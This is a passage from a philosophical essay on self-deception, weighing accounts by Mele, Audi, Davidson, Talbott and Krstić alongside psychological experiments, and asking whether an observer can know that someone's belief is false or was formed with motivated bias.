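Mele is willing to grant that many of the students did try, that they had a motive, and that most of the denials were sincere. But he argues that they need not have believed, at any level, that they were trying. Their desire for a healthy heart and their belief that a shift would be a sign of one are enough to explain what they did. He compares them to a woman who enrolls in law school because she wants her parents' love and thinks they would love her if she were a successful lawyer. She believes she is enrolling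 only because she wants to be a lawyer. She need not know her other reason, even unconsciously. To infer the hidden belief from the motive, Quattrone and Tversky would need to show that people always recognize at some level what is moving them, and they do not defend that claim.

The students may still be self-deceived on Mele's account, because their wish for a healthy heart may have led them to believe falsely that they were not trying. Quattrone and Tversky suggest this would have been easy because most people think they cannot control their heart or their pain threshold, so they would find it hard to see how they could have produced the shift on purpose.

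The experiment shows more about the students as a group than about any one of them. Because the two groups heard opposite things and shifted in opposite directions, it is reasonable to conclude that what they heard affected their tolerance. But a student who kept his arm in longer the second time might have done so anyway, perhaps because he knew what to expect, in which case his denial could be true.

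Later experiments suggest a middle position between one belief and two. *Effort denial in self-deception* reports that women changed their tolerance of pain when this would be a good sign about the future quality of their skin, but their judgments of their own effort implied the opposite. The proposed explanation is that people divide their confidence between two possible causes of their behavior, their own choice and something beyond their control, and shift it toward the more flattering one. A woman might be 0.7 confident that her body simply bore the pain and 0.3 confident that she made herself bear it. An observer would then look for a convenient change in confidence, which may be as hard to see as a hidden belief.

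*Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010) describes four experiments in which people tracked dots as fast as they could, after hearing that speed was a sign of either above- or below-average intelligence. Self-deception appeared only when the feedback on their performance was vague rather than precise. This fits the idea that people exploit uncertainty about their own behavior, but it does not rule out a hidden belief, because precise feedback might also make such a belief harder to keep hidden.

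### Saying it without believing it

Robert Audi, who proposed the plane crash case, thinks it lacks a conflict between what the man says and what he knows. In Audi's view, a self-deceiver sincerely avows p, or is disposed to, but at some level knows or truly believes not-p. He does not have to believe p, so Audi's account does not require him to hold contradictory beliefs.

Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024), in *Self-Deception: A Case Study in Folk Conceptual Structure*, describe Audi's example of a woman dying of cancer. She knows more about medicine than most people and is aware of the signs, including her own long decline, but has avoided letting her doctor give her a prognosis. She talks about recovering and makes long-term plans, but her talk lacks full conviction and is often followed by bouts of anxiety or depression. Audi holds that she is sincere in saying she will recover but need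 not really believe it.

Audi's account makes part of an observer's task easier. Her friends can hear her say that she will recover, and they need to establish only that she is sincere, not that she believes it. They must still show that she unconsciously believes she won't. They must also know that she won't, because Audi requires the unconscious belief to be true.

On Audi's account, an observer may have less to find out about a person's past. Audi thinks that whether someone is self-deceived depends mainly on the state she is in and less on how she got there, whereas Mele's causal condition is about how she came to have her belief. If she is self-deceived, Audi says, then so is a perfect replica of her at the moment of its creation, even though the replica has no past in which it could have mistreated evidence. Audi also focuses on the person's state when he denies that Ike, who forged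 his own diary, is self-deceived. Ike has caused himself to be deceived, but once he has forgotten the forgery he may be in the same state as anyone who innocently trusts a false record.

Audi's account has difficulty explaining some of what self-deceivers do. Van Leeuwen (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who insists that her failing business is picking up and takes out a loan because she expects profits soon. If she merely says that the business will recover, without believing it, it is hard to see why she would borrow the money. But she might also avoid her accountant. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser uses this kind of behavior to argue that self-deceivers do not really believe what they claim. On his view, she falsely believes that she believes the business will recover.

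The loan suggests that she believes p, and the avoidance suggests that she believes not-p or at least fears it. Mele can explain both by saying she believes the business will recover but thinks there is a significant chance it won't. Audi has to explain the loan differently, perhaps as an attempt to keep up appearances to herself. An observer who knew only about the loan and the accountant could not decide between the two accounts.

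### Looking for an intention

Davidson and other intentionalists think that a self-deceiver is trying to influence his own beliefs. Davidson's example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos knows the examiner personally, though, and hopes this will help. The thought of failing is so painful that he sets out to make himself believe he will pass, and looks for reasons to think so.

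On Davidson's account, Carlos's friends would have to find both that he is aware he will probably fail and that he intends to believe otherwise. The intention is harder to establish. If Carlos spends his evenings remembering his smoothest drives, he may be trying to believe that he will pass, or only trying to feel better, as Mele says of Beth and her photographs. The two aims could produce the same behavior and the same false belief.

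Davidson divides the mind to keep the two beliefs apart, which adds to the difficulty. Van Leeuwen points out that if one part of Carlos's mind literally deceives the main part, it must have the goal of deceiving, believe the contrary proposition, pass information to the main part and know what the main part already knows. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that this makes the self-deceiver look like a victim of something like multiple personality. In *Self-deception as self-signalling*, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) nonetheless treat the idea that part of the self manipulates information as a serious rival to accounts like Mele's.

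José Luis Bermúdez defends a less demanding intentionalism, in which Carlos may intend only to make himself believe that he will pass, whether or not it is true, and need not intend to deceive himself. He then needs no prior belief that he will fail, and he need not be conscious of his intention. An observer would still have to establish the intention, but not the belief that he will fail.

Bermúdez thinks we need an intention to explain why only some people are biased. Two people may believe p, want it equally badly to be true and receive the same evidence against it, yet only one may give up the belief. Bermúdez suggests that the other intends to keep believing. Mele replies, to a similar argument, that something must explain why one person formed this intention and the other did not. Whatever explains this might also explain the bias directly. For instance, one person may be much more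 afraid of holding a false belief. This reply seems right, so an observer who sees two people respond differently to the same evidence cannot infer that one of them intends to keep believing.

William Talbott agrees with Mele that self-deception is not intentional deception, but he thinks that self-deceivers intentionally bias their own thinking. He traces this to a desire to believe p regardless of whether it is true, which he defines by how a person ranks four outcomes:

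1. She believes p, and p is true.
2. She believes p, and p is false.
3. She does not believe p, and p is false.
4. She does not believe p, and p is true.

Someone with this desire prefers either of the first two outcomes to either of the last two. Someone who wants an accurate belief prefers the first to the fourth and the third to the second.

Talbott argues that for a person with the first ranking, biased thinking has a higher expected utility than unbiased thinking, given some usually uncontroversial assumptions. Suppose that a patient has a 0.3 chance of recovering. Believing that she will recover is worth 10 to her if she does and 6 if she doesn't, while not believing it is worth 3 if she does and 2 if she doesn't. If she thinks impartially, her chance of coming to believe it is 0.9 if she will recover and 0.1 if she won't. Her expected utility is then 0.3 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3) + 0.7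 × (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2), or about 4.5. If biased thinking raises those chances to 0.95 and 0.7, her expected utility rises to about 6.3. These numbers are invented, but the result does not depend on them, because her ranking favors anything that makes her more likely to believe she will recover, whether or not she will, provided that it has no other drawbacks.

This shows that a person could have a reason to bias her thinking, but not that she does it for that reason. Talbott's more direct evidence is how resourcefully self-deceivers resist the suggestion that they believe something only because they want to. He mentions the Freemen, a white supremacist group, who defended their doctrines by selective quotation, reinterpretation of contrary evidence and intimidation. He finds it hard to believe that blind mechanisms could do all this. But people who think they are right also defend their beliefs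 resourcefully. Talbott concedes, too, that nobody is close to designing a decisive experimental test.

Gibson (2020), in *Self-deception as omission*, moves the intention to a later stage. A belief that p may first arise from an automatic bias. The person then becomes self-deceived if, because she wants p to be true, she intentionally omits to look for or take in the available evidence against it, and so keeps her belief. An observer does not have to find out how the belief began. Nor does he have to show that p is false, because Gibson's condition, which is only meant to be sufficient, does not require it. But he does have to know why she avoided the evidence. The businesswoman may be avoiding her accountant to protect her belief, or because she owes him money.

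### Looking for a function

Krstić (2025) argues in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* that Mele's account, by leaving out intentions, counts mistakes as deception. When Mele told his son that the keys were on the desk, Krstić argues, he misled his son by mistake, which is not deception. Krstić says the same of Sid on Mele's account. Sid's desire explains why he believes that Roz loves him, but the belief is false because he reasons badly, which is a mistake.

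Krstić replaces the intention to mislead with the function of misleading. A thing's function is what natural selection or a comparable process recently selected it for. Some women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils, which made them look more beautiful. According to Krstić, it did so by giving a false impression of sexual interest, since people's pupils widen when they look at someone they find attractive. The women did not know this and only wanted to look beautiful. Krstić argues that they still engaged in deception, because the function of enlarging their pupils was to mislead.

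Krstić proposes that a person deceives himself about p when he meets three conditions:

1. He does something in a certain context because of a desire, emotion or interest, or as part of a strategy that may be unconscious.
2. The function of doing it in that context is to mislead. If it also brings some further result, such as less anxiety, it does so much better than other actions would.
3. Because of this function, he becomes misled about p.

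On this account, Sid is self-deceived after all, because the function of his rationalizing is to mislead him, whether or not he knows it. The account requires neither a second belief nor an intention, though it allows for both. It also doesn't require Sid to believe against his evidence, or p to be false, since he could be misled about a true p by, for instance, believing it without justification. So an observer need not establish Mele's falsity and warrant conditions.

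An observer would have to establish what Sid's rationalizing is for, and he cannot do that by watching Sid. Krstić regards it as fairly uncontroversial that rationalizations are designed to mislead, but Mele could say that people look for confirmation because this is quick and usually works, and that it misleads them only as a side effect. Sid would think and behave the same way on either view. The disagreement is about the history of a kind of behavior, and Sid's friends are unlikely to know that history.

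Krstić acknowledges a related difficulty. Suppose a man believes his wife loves him, although all the evidence suggests she married him for his money, and he seems to ignore some unpleasant truths. Ignoring them might have the function of misleading him, but it might also be an involuntary response to stress, or willful ignorance. Krstić replies that defining self-deception and saying how to identify it are separate tasks, and that the article is about the first. That is reasonable, but it doesn't give the man's friends a way to tell which explanation is correct.

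### Which account do people follow?

Mele and Audi both claim to describe self-deception as people ordinarily understand it. To test such claims, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen gave people versions of Mele's stories about Beth, Betty, Don and Sid. In their first experiment, 160 adults rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that a story was a case of self-deception. The versions differed in whether the character knew the truth deep down, whether they intended to acquire the false belief and whether they acquired it.

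Success raised the ratings by about 14 points, knowing the truth by about 8 and intention by about 6. But the average rating was above 50 for every version, even when all three features were absent. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen conclude that each feature is sufficient but not necessary in the ordinary concept. The results support the claim that the features are not necessary better than the claim that each is sufficient. If people call Beth self-deceived when she has none of the features, having one of them cannot be why they call her that. In every version she focused on flattering photographs, which may have been enough for many participants. They also tended to think that she wanted to make herself believe she was the favorite, even in versions where she did not.

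The second experiment, with 304 participants, varied why the character saw one-sided evidence. In one set of stories, Beth looks mostly at photographs of her father hiking, either because hiking was her favorite thing to do with him, because those photographs happen to draw her eye, or because the others are missing. She may then come to believe that he liked hiking. Ratings for the motivated version were about 5 points higher than for the unmotivated bias and about 10 points higher than for the missing photographs. Forming the belief again added about 13 points. People treat motivation as important, as Mele would expect, but they don't reserve the word "self-deception" for motivated cases.

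These averages could hide a disagreement, with some participants applying Davidson's fixed definition and others Mele's. Or each participant might have weighed several features, as people may do when they judge how birdlike an animal is. In the third experiment, 110 people therefore judged 48 stories each, answering yes or no. For each person, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen compared a model with a single all-or-nothing criterion to one in which every feature adds some weight.

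One weighted model, which fitted ten of the participants, added 3.58 points for acquiring the false belief, 2.33 for intention, 2.13 for bias and 1.47 for knowing the truth beforehand, and then subtracted 5.70. A total of zero means that the person is equally likely to say yes or no. A biased character who acquires the false belief without intending to or knowing the truth scores 0.01, so these ten people were about evenly split between yes and no on a case close to what Mele considers ordinary self-deception. If the character also knew the truth, the probability of a yes would rise to about 0.8.

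The weighted model fitted better for 49 of the 110 participants and the single criterion for 13. For the other 48, the difference was too small to favor either. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen say that a majority weighed several features, but on this measure 45 percent did. A second statistical test was more favorable to their claim, with the weighted model adding something for 58 percent of participants and the single criterion for 32 percent. The safer conclusion is that, among participants whose answers distinguished the two models, weighing features was much more common than applying a fixed definition.

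If ordinary usage is the standard, these results count against the view that self-deception strictly requires an intention, a hidden true belief or even a false belief. They count more against Mele's stronger claim, that people enter self-deception in acquiring a belief only if the belief is false, than against his list of conditions, which he never claimed were necessary. But Isern-Mas and Hannikainen asked about "a case of self-deception," and they suggest that people might answer differently if asked whether Beth "is deceiving herself," which sounds more like a process than a result.

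But ordinary usage may not be the right standard. Mele himself thinks that people may be good at recognizing self-deception in a story but poor at explaining it. People could recognize many diseases long before they knew what caused them, and a survey of their beliefs about the causes would not have been a good guide to medicine. If self-deception is a real psychological process, the best account of it could similarly differ from what most people would say, but if the word just covers a loose family of cases, there may be no single correct account.

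The participants also had an advantage over anyone who judges a real person. They learned from the stories what Beth's father really felt, what she knew deep down, and whether she came to believe that she was his favorite. Beth's mother, watching her look through the album, would have to work all of this out for herself. Even with this advantage, many participants seem to have wavered.

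## Can an observer know that the belief is false?

Johnson begins with Mele's falsity condition. His objection is brief, and in steps it runs as follows:

1. An observer can definitively attribute self-deception in believing p only if he knows that p is false.
2. Often nobody knows that p is false, or only the subject is in a position to know it.
3. So often no observer can make a definitive attribution.

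The first premise follows from the falsity condition, because a definitive attribution leaves no condition in doubt. Whether observers need that much certainty is a separate question. The second premise covers cases where nobody can find out whether p is true, and cases where only the subject can, and ought to. In the second kind of case, the subject hasn't found out, since he still believes p, so nobody knows that p is false there either.

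Johnson concludes that nobody can make definitive attributions in everyday life, a claim that "often" is too weak to support. A further argument of his might support it. People may be able to enter or stay in self-deception only while they have no definitive grounds within reach for knowing the truth about p. If so, the uncertainty that makes self-deception possible also makes a definitive attribution impossible. But only the subject needs to lack access to those grounds, or not have them in mind. Helen's hotel bill is in a drawer that she has not opened, but somebody else could open it. Johnson's argument works only if observers have no better evidence than the subject, and that depends on what the belief is about. Johnson himself allows a possible exception when later events fully expose the belief as false.

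### Four kinds of belief

Sally's affair can be verified. She and Jones both know that Sam is wrong, so neither half of the second premise applies. Sam may be the worst placed to find out, because a woman having an affair usually takes more care to hide it from her husband than from the staff of a local lounge. Sam's friend has heard only about some outings, so he does not yet know that Sam is wrong, but he could find out, as could a detective.

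It would be harder to establish that a jealous husband is wrong. An observer who thinks he is self-deceived has to establish that his wife is faithful, and no number of photographs could prove that, though a single one might prove that Sally is having an affair. The wife knows whether she is faithful, but her husband refuses to take her word for it, and an observer may not be sure that she is telling the truth either.

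Forecasts are different because nobody can check them yet. A week before his driving test, Carlos believes he will pass. His instructor has watched hundreds of learners and is probably a better judge of his driving, though Carlos knows better how much he will practice before the test. If he fails, everyone will know that his belief was false. Friends who called him self-deceived before the test may have been right to doubt him, but they did not know then that his belief was false.

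Even the result may not show whether Carlos's belief was false if he believed only that he had a 0.8 chance of passing. Suppose the instructor put it at 0.2. A failure is four times as likely on the instructor's figure as on Carlos's, so if Carlos fails, someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should become 0.8 confident in the instructor's. The failure is good evidence against Carlos's belief but doesn't prove it false, because people with a 0.8 chance of passing still fail one time in five.

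Johnson's premise looks strongest for beliefs about one's own feelings, to which philosophers say a person has "privileged access." Bilgrami (2010) writes in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* that the term expresses an intuition that self-knowledge is more direct and less prone to error than other knowledge, though he thinks both ideas need refining and perhaps revising. The intuition is very plausible for a headache but less so for resentment, which can show itself over years in what a person does. Suppose Nina believes that she does not resent her sister's success, but her husband notices that she changes the subject whenever her sister gets a promotion and finds reasons to miss the celebrations. He may see the pattern more clearly than she does, but the explanation may just be that she finds her sister's colleagues dull.

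Observers sometimes know more about a person's state of mind than he does. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes experiments in which the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his collaborators sat in a steel chamber while a pump lowered the air pressure. Haldane always felt confident of his own sanity and realized only afterward that he could not have been sane. In one test, onlookers saw that the two men inside were blue, very shaky and hardly able to stand, so they opened the emergency tap. The notes from the chamber contain an indignant entry that "some bastard has turned tap." The onlookers could be confident because they knew what a lack of oxygen does to people. Nina's husband has no such clear signs of resentment to go by, and it is even less clear what signs would show that an AI system is wrong about its own consciousness.

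For value judgments, there may be no fact to know. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You have heard every performer at a high-school music contest and are convinced that Kirsten played significantly better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks that Aksel played better, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. Baghramian, Carter and Cosker-Rowland, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Disagreement*, describe Max Kölbel's suggestion that some disagreements involve no mistake. If you find swimming in a lake pleasant and I don't, perhaps neither of us is wrong. If musical merit is like that, the father's belief is not false, so he cannot be self-deceived in holding it, however biased he is. Philosophers also dispute whether moral disagreements are like this, so the same doubt may arise about a landlord who believes that his rents are fair.

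An observer still has two ways to show that the father is wrong. If there are facts about musical merit, an experienced judge is probably better placed to know them than either parent. If merit instead depends on each listener's standards, the father may be wrong by his own. Suppose he has always said that accuracy matters most, and a recording shows that Aksel played a dozen wrong notes and Kirsten none. An observer could then know that his belief is false by the standard he accepts, without deciding whether that standard is right.

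### Dropping the charge of falsehood

An observer who cannot establish that p is false could avoid the word "deceived" and say only that a desire has biased how the subject treats the evidence. None of Mele's other three conditions requires p to be false. Sam's friend could therefore say that Sam believes what he wants to believe, and the friend could be right even if Sally and Jones are only planning a surprise party.

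Biased thinking can still reach the truth, though Ballantyne notes that it carries a risk of error. Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a pollster who interviews a thousand people from one small city that happens to be perfectly representative of the country, so his bad method produces an accurate result. In his book *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly considers someone who believes, without any empirical evidence, that pit bulls are dangerous. In the example they are dangerous, so the belief is both biased and true.

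The weaker charge, that Sam is biased, is safer, but he can accept it and still believe that Sally is faithful. If he agreed that he was self-deceived in believing this, he would have to agree that it is false. His bias gives him a reason to be less confident in his judgment and to look at the evidence again, but the evidence may still support his belief.

He might even know that she is faithful. In *Bias* (2022), Kelly defends the possibility of what he calls biased knowing, and points out that a severely biased person can be highly reliable if the bias happens to suit the circumstances. A mother who is always inclined to believe her daughter will rarely be wrong if her daughter rarely lies. Philosophers may disagree about whether the mother knows that her daughter is telling the truth, but it would be odd to call her deceived about it. An observer who says only that she is biased leaves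 open whether she is wrong about her daughter.

Dropping the requirement that the belief be false can also weaken the case for bias. The businesswoman insists that her business is picking up. If an auditor shows that it has been losing money faster every month, her belief needs explaining, and a strong wish for the business to survive is a natural explanation. If nobody yet knows how the business is doing, she may simply understand her trade better than her critics do. Her critics can call her biased without asserting that she is wrong, but many of them would not have suspected bias if they had not already thought her wrong.

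### Attributing bias to someone who disagrees

Sam will not accept his friend's word that Sally is unfaithful, because that is what they disagree about. Unless the friend has evidence such as a photograph, he is relying on his own opinion about whether Sally is unfaithful to say that Sam's belief is false.

Ballantyne uses the word "debunking" for reasoning that moves from the claim that someone is biased about p to the conclusion that we have reason to give less weight to what they say about it. He asks what entitles us to say that someone is biased. He rejects the following argument: I am right about p, so you are wrong; you have the same evidence and ability as I do, and you have not just made a slip, so you must be biased. His objection is that people could use this argument to dismiss anyone who disagreed with them, even someone who knew much more than they did. Sam could use the same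 argument against his friend.

An observer has a better argument when the evidence leaves only one reasonable conclusion. Ballantyne cites Peter van Inwagen's example of the Flat Earth Society, some of whose members are very clever and have seen the photographs taken from space. We can reasonably conclude that something has gone wrong in their thinking. But Ballantyne points out that we rarely have such strong evidence in the disagreements we care about. Sam's friend may not have it either, and if he found it and showed it to Sam, Sam might stop believing that Sally is faithful.

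The music contest suggests a third argument. You can discount the opinion of Aksel's father without assuming that Kirsten played better, because parents tend to overrate their children's performances. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, thinks we should treat people who disagree with us in the same way, assessing an opposing belief independently of our own initial reasoning about the disputed matter. Ballantyne adds that we also need to look for anything that might counteract the bias. For example, the father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoritism.

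This argument supports the claim that the father is biased, but his being Aksel's father does not show that Aksel played worse. Your evidence for that is still what you heard. The argument helps indirectly, because if you have reason to discount the father's opinion, his disagreement gives you less reason to doubt your own. You could then reasonably believe both that he is wrong and that he is biased, without having inferred either from the other.

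But the father may be able to say the same about you, especially if you are Kirsten's piano teacher. It is usually easy to think of a bias for either side. *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) uses the example of whether to colonize the moon. Opponents might have an innate preference for green forests and grasslands, while supporters might have absorbed Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for technology. Sam, too, might suspect that his friend has always envied his marriage. Thinking of a possible motive does not show that it affected anyone's judgment.

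The friend may look inward and find no envy, but this should not reassure him much. Ballantyne reviews psychological research on the "bias blind spot," the tendency to see bias more in others than in oneself. People judge others mainly by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which does not reveal most biases. In some experiments, people read and listened to detailed reports of what others had been thinking. They believed the reports but still attributed more bias to the others than to themselves. People also suspect more bias in those they disagree with. In another experiment, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interested bias to him than did students who agreed with it.

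Sam's friend may not be biased, but he needs a better reason to trust himself than feeling fair, just as the men in Haldane's chamber needed a better test than feeling sane. Ballantyne concludes that we can debunk our opponents less often than we would like, and so should hold some of our controversial views with less confidence. The friend should therefore be less confident that Sam is wrong, unless he can find better evidence about Sally or a good independent reason to discount Sam's opinion. Husbands often find it hard to believe that their wives are unfaithful, which gives him one such reason.

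### Can the subject return the charge?

Kelly thinks that we often have to regard our opponents as biased, even if we know nothing about their psychology except that they disagree with us. On his account, bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as accuracy. He compares a biased person to an archer whose arrows regularly land low and to the left, rather than to one whose misses have no pattern.

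Suppose Maria thinks that most of a government's ten main policies have failed, and Paul thinks that all ten have succeeded. If Maria is right, Paul's mistakes all favor the government, so she can't easily keep her own opinions and also think that his are unbiased. The same is true of Paul's view of her. Kelly uses this to explain why people accused of bias so often reply that the accuser is the biased one. Kishore (2024), reviewing *Bias*, finds Kelly's account particularly illuminating here because it explains how both charges can be rational.

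Maria can't yet conclude that Paul is self-deceived. He may make one-sided mistakes because the only newspaper in his town supports the government, and not because he wants the government to succeed. The reviewer who discusses the pit bulls objects that such mistakes need not involve bias at all, and gives the example of people who once believed that the sun goes around the earth because they followed misleading evidence. Whether or not we call Paul biased, his opinions alone don't show that a desire produced them. For the same reason, Sam's friend can't establish Mele's bias condition just from the fact that Sam disagrees with him, and a single false belief doesn't show a pattern of one-sided mistakes anyway.

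Kelly thinks that a person who is in fact unbiased is generally better able than a biased one to resist the doubts that disagreement raises. He also suggests that "the rich get richer," because someone with accurate views on a topic will tend to judge other people and sources well and so learn more from them, while a biased person will tend to trust the wrong ones.

Matheson (2024), in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, argues that an unbiased person should not rely on being unbiased to conclude that an opponent is biased. One of his complaints is that Kelly does not take seriously the intuition that the victim of a deceiving demon, whose experiences are just like ours, is as justified in her beliefs as we are. The reviewer makes a similar point with Truenorth, a man who has inherited a reliable sense of direction but has no evidence of it. Blindfolded at a party, he points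 north correctly ten times in a row without being told the results as he goes. The reviewer thinks that Truenorth is no more rational in believing that he is pointing north than someone who guesses correctly. If so, being unbiased would not by itself make Sam's friend more rational than Sam. Kelly stands by his view in *Bias Defended* (2024), a reply to his critics.

Even if Kelly is right, the friend may be unable to tell whether he is the one with the advantage. Kelly himself argues that introspection cannot reliably detect one's own biases, and that this is a necessary truth, not just a fact about human psychology. Machuca (2024), in *Disagreement*, goes further, arguing that our information about ourselves and our opponents is usually so limited or inaccurate that trusting ourselves can rarely settle who is right. That seems fair when each side has only an opinion, but it is less convincing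 when someone can check the disputed fact.

So Sam can likewise say that his friend's belief is false, and until one of them has better evidence about Sally, neither claim is much better supported than the other. They could get that evidence by asking Sally where she goes or hiring the detective. But Sam cannot so easily accuse his friend of self-deception. Sam clearly has a strong motive to believe that Sally is faithful, whereas he would need to find a desire or emotion that could explain why his friend believes the opposite.

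You and Aksel's father could try something similar by playing recordings of both performances to judges who know neither student. If the judges preferred Kirsten's, you would have more than your own opinion to rely on. But if musical merit is a matter of taste, the father could reply that the judges merely share your taste.

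## Can an observer tell which evidence is relevant and whether it was treated with bias?

Suppose that Sam's friend hires a detective and learns that Sally is having an affair. The friend then knows that Sam's belief is false, but Sam might have made an honest mistake. Mele's bias condition requires that a desire or emotion distorted how Sam treated the evidence, and Johnson's second objection is that observers cannot establish this. The objection contains three claims. The first is that it is notoriously hard to establish what evidence is relevant to a proposition, and that people can misjudge relevance without any motive. The second is that there is no standard of unbiased weighting. The third is that an observer cannot tell from the weights a person gives to evidence whether a motive lies behind them.

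### Relevance, weights and motives

A mother who believes her teenage son does not use drugs might cite his good grades as evidence. The school counselor, who has known several drug users with excellent grades, thinks grades are almost irrelevant. If the counselor is right, the mother has misjudged their relevance, but perhaps only because she has never met a drug user who did well at school, in which case she would say the same about anyone's son.

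This is less of a problem for the bias condition than Johnson suggests. That condition requires only that the data seem relevant and that the mother's wishes have affected how she interprets them, so the counselor need not settle what grades really show about drug use. To apply the warrant condition, however, the counselor would have to know how relevant the grades really are.

Johnson points out that giving conflicting pieces of evidence equal weight is not necessarily less biased than giving them unequal weight. Suppose a man's dermatologist wants to remove a mole that his family doctor considers harmless. The dermatologist knows more about skin, so her opinion should count for more, but it is hard to say whether it should count three times as much or ten. A friend who would have said ten can't accuse the man of bias just because he says three. Mele's ideal of an inquiry that aims only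 at truth does not settle the figure either, since two people who met that ideal could still disagree.

But the friend may not need to know the right figure, because a person misinterprets data in Mele's sense when he reads them differently than he would have without the desire. If the man would count the dermatologist's opinion ten times as heavily when judging a stranger's mole, but counts it only three times as heavily for his own because he dreads surgery, his dread has biased him, whichever figure is better. This largely answers Johnson's complaint about the missing standard, but the friend now has to find out how the man would have thought without the dread.

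A person's reasoning may not reveal whether they treated the evidence with bias. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memories for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion, and don't realize that they might have found different ones if they had wanted the opposite conclusion. If they can't find a good enough justification, they often give up the conclusion. So when they do keep it, their biased reasoning may look quite reasonable to an observer.

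Biased reasoning may even be better than unbiased reasoning. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope in which participants learned that a witness to a hit-and-run accident said the cab was green, how likely the witness was to be right, and how common green cabs were. If 15 percent of cabs are green and the witness is right 80 percent of the time, then out of 100 cabs he would correctly call 12 of the 15 green ones green and wrongly call 17 of the other 85 green. So the chance that a cab he calls green is green is 12 in 29, or about 41 percent. Someone who ignored how rare green cabs are would say 80 percent.

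People typically ignore the base rate in the cab problem. But when Ginossar and Trope asked participants to answer as if they were the green cab company's lawyer, the participants took it into account. They may have been arguing a case rather than saying what they believed. Still, an observer who saw only how people used the figures, and took poor reasoning as the sign of a motive, would have suspected the people who had not been given a motive instead of those who had.

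The psychologists Roy Baumeister and Karen Leith, commenting on Mele's article, think that self-deception generally stays hidden in this way because each step is plausible on its own. A student who says an exam was unfair may be right, and so may someone who dismisses a criticism as prejudice. Baumeister and Leith argue that we can see the bias only by comparing many judgments, for example by noticing that the students who complain about the exam didn't get the top grades.

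### Whether the bias caused the belief

Mele's causal condition, which Johnson does not discuss, gives observers a further problem. Suppose that Don, the academic with the rejected paper, reads the referees' comments hopefully and misjudges them. On the same day, a senior colleague whom he trusts wrongly tells him that the referees were mistaken. Don now has a false belief about the rejection and has treated the evidence in a biased way. But if the colleague's opinion alone convinced him, he does not meet the causal condition, because his biased reading did not cause the belief.

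An observer might ask whether Don would have believed the same thing if he had read the comments impartially. If not, the biased reading probably mattered. It may have mattered even if he would have, because Don could have made up his mind while reading, before he heard from the colleague who would otherwise have convinced him. Knowing what Don believed between the reading and the conversation would help, but observers rarely have a record of that.

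### Comparing people with different motives

An observer can make more progress by comparing people who have the same evidence but want different things. If they are otherwise alike and reach different conclusions, their different desires are the best explanation. The observer can infer this without knowing which conclusion is right or how much weight each piece of evidence deserves.

Mele finds a 1987 study by Kunda especially persuasive. In it, 75 female and 86 male undergraduates read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women and strongly advising them to avoid it in any form. According to the article, caffeine raised the concentration of a substance called cAMP in the breast and so caused fibrocystic disease, which in its advanced stages was associated with breast cancer. The students then rated, on a six-point scale, how convinced they were that caffeine was connected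 with the disease and with cAMP. The men served as a control group because the article did not threaten them personally.

Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little, and considerably less convinced than the men. Among the men, caffeine consumption made much less difference, and the heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than the others. When Kunda described the dangers as fairly modest in another study, women who were heavy consumers were no less convinced than women who were light ones.

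Kunda's explanation is that the threatened women were trying to stay optimistic about their health. Mele suggests that they may have looked much harder than the other students for flaws in the article, or may have read it less carefully, so that it made less of an impression on them. The ratings don't show which they did, but either would be a motivationally biased treatment of the evidence.

So the study is good evidence that some people meet the bias condition. It also supports the causal condition, though less directly, because Kunda measured how convinced the women were, not how they reached their views. It does not establish the falsity condition, since the women may have been right to doubt the article, and those who were less convinced than the others may not even have disbelieved it. The warrant condition also remains open, because each woman could weigh the article against what she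 already knew about caffeine.

### Explanations that need no motive

The women's prior knowledge might also explain their doubts. Kunda recounts that in the 1970s critics argued that people's prior beliefs could explain all the research said to show motivated reasoning. For example, a 1965 study found that smokers were less persuaded than nonsmokers by the Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. The smokers may not have wanted to believe the report, but they may also have already thought smoking fairly safe, perhaps because they knew many healthy smokers. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) say that later researchers turned to novel issues for this reason.

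One team invented an enzyme deficiency and told some people that they had it. Those people rated it as less serious than others did. Kunda points out that prior beliefs might still explain the result, even though nobody could have had an earlier opinion about the invented condition. Students tend to assume that they are healthier than average, so they may infer that a deficiency they have can't be very serious.

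In the caffeine study, Kunda used the men as a comparison to deal with this problem. If heavy coffee drinkers tend to think coffee is harmless, the men who drank a lot of it should also have doubted the article, but they didn't. The modest version of the threat also helps, because a general belief that coffee is harmless should make people doubt modest dangers as well as serious ones.

I think one unmotivated explanation remains partly plausible. A woman who has drunk five cups a day for ten years without any sign of breast disease has evidence against the article that no man has. That evidence counts more against a serious disease than against a mild one, which she might not have noticed. This explanation seems less likely than Kunda's, especially for young students who may not have been drinking coffee for long, but the design doesn't exclude it.

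The women had chosen how much caffeine to consume, so the heavy and light consumers could have differed in other ways. An experimenter can avoid this by assigning motives at random. Klein and Kunda did so in 1989 with students who were expecting to play a history trivia game. All the students saw a sample of another player's answers, every one of them correct. Those who expected him to be their partner judged him better at history than those who expected him to be their opponent. The students expecting an opponent still thought he was better than average, but they rated the average student more highly and thought luck mattered more in the game, which made his perfect score less impressive.

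Because chance decided which students had the player as a partner, the two groups should have started with much the same beliefs about students, luck and history. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the caffeine study that the bias condition was met. It also gives some evidence of how students may have reasoned their way to the conclusion they wanted. But it is no better at showing that their beliefs were false, because a student who wanted the player to be good at history might have judged him correctly.

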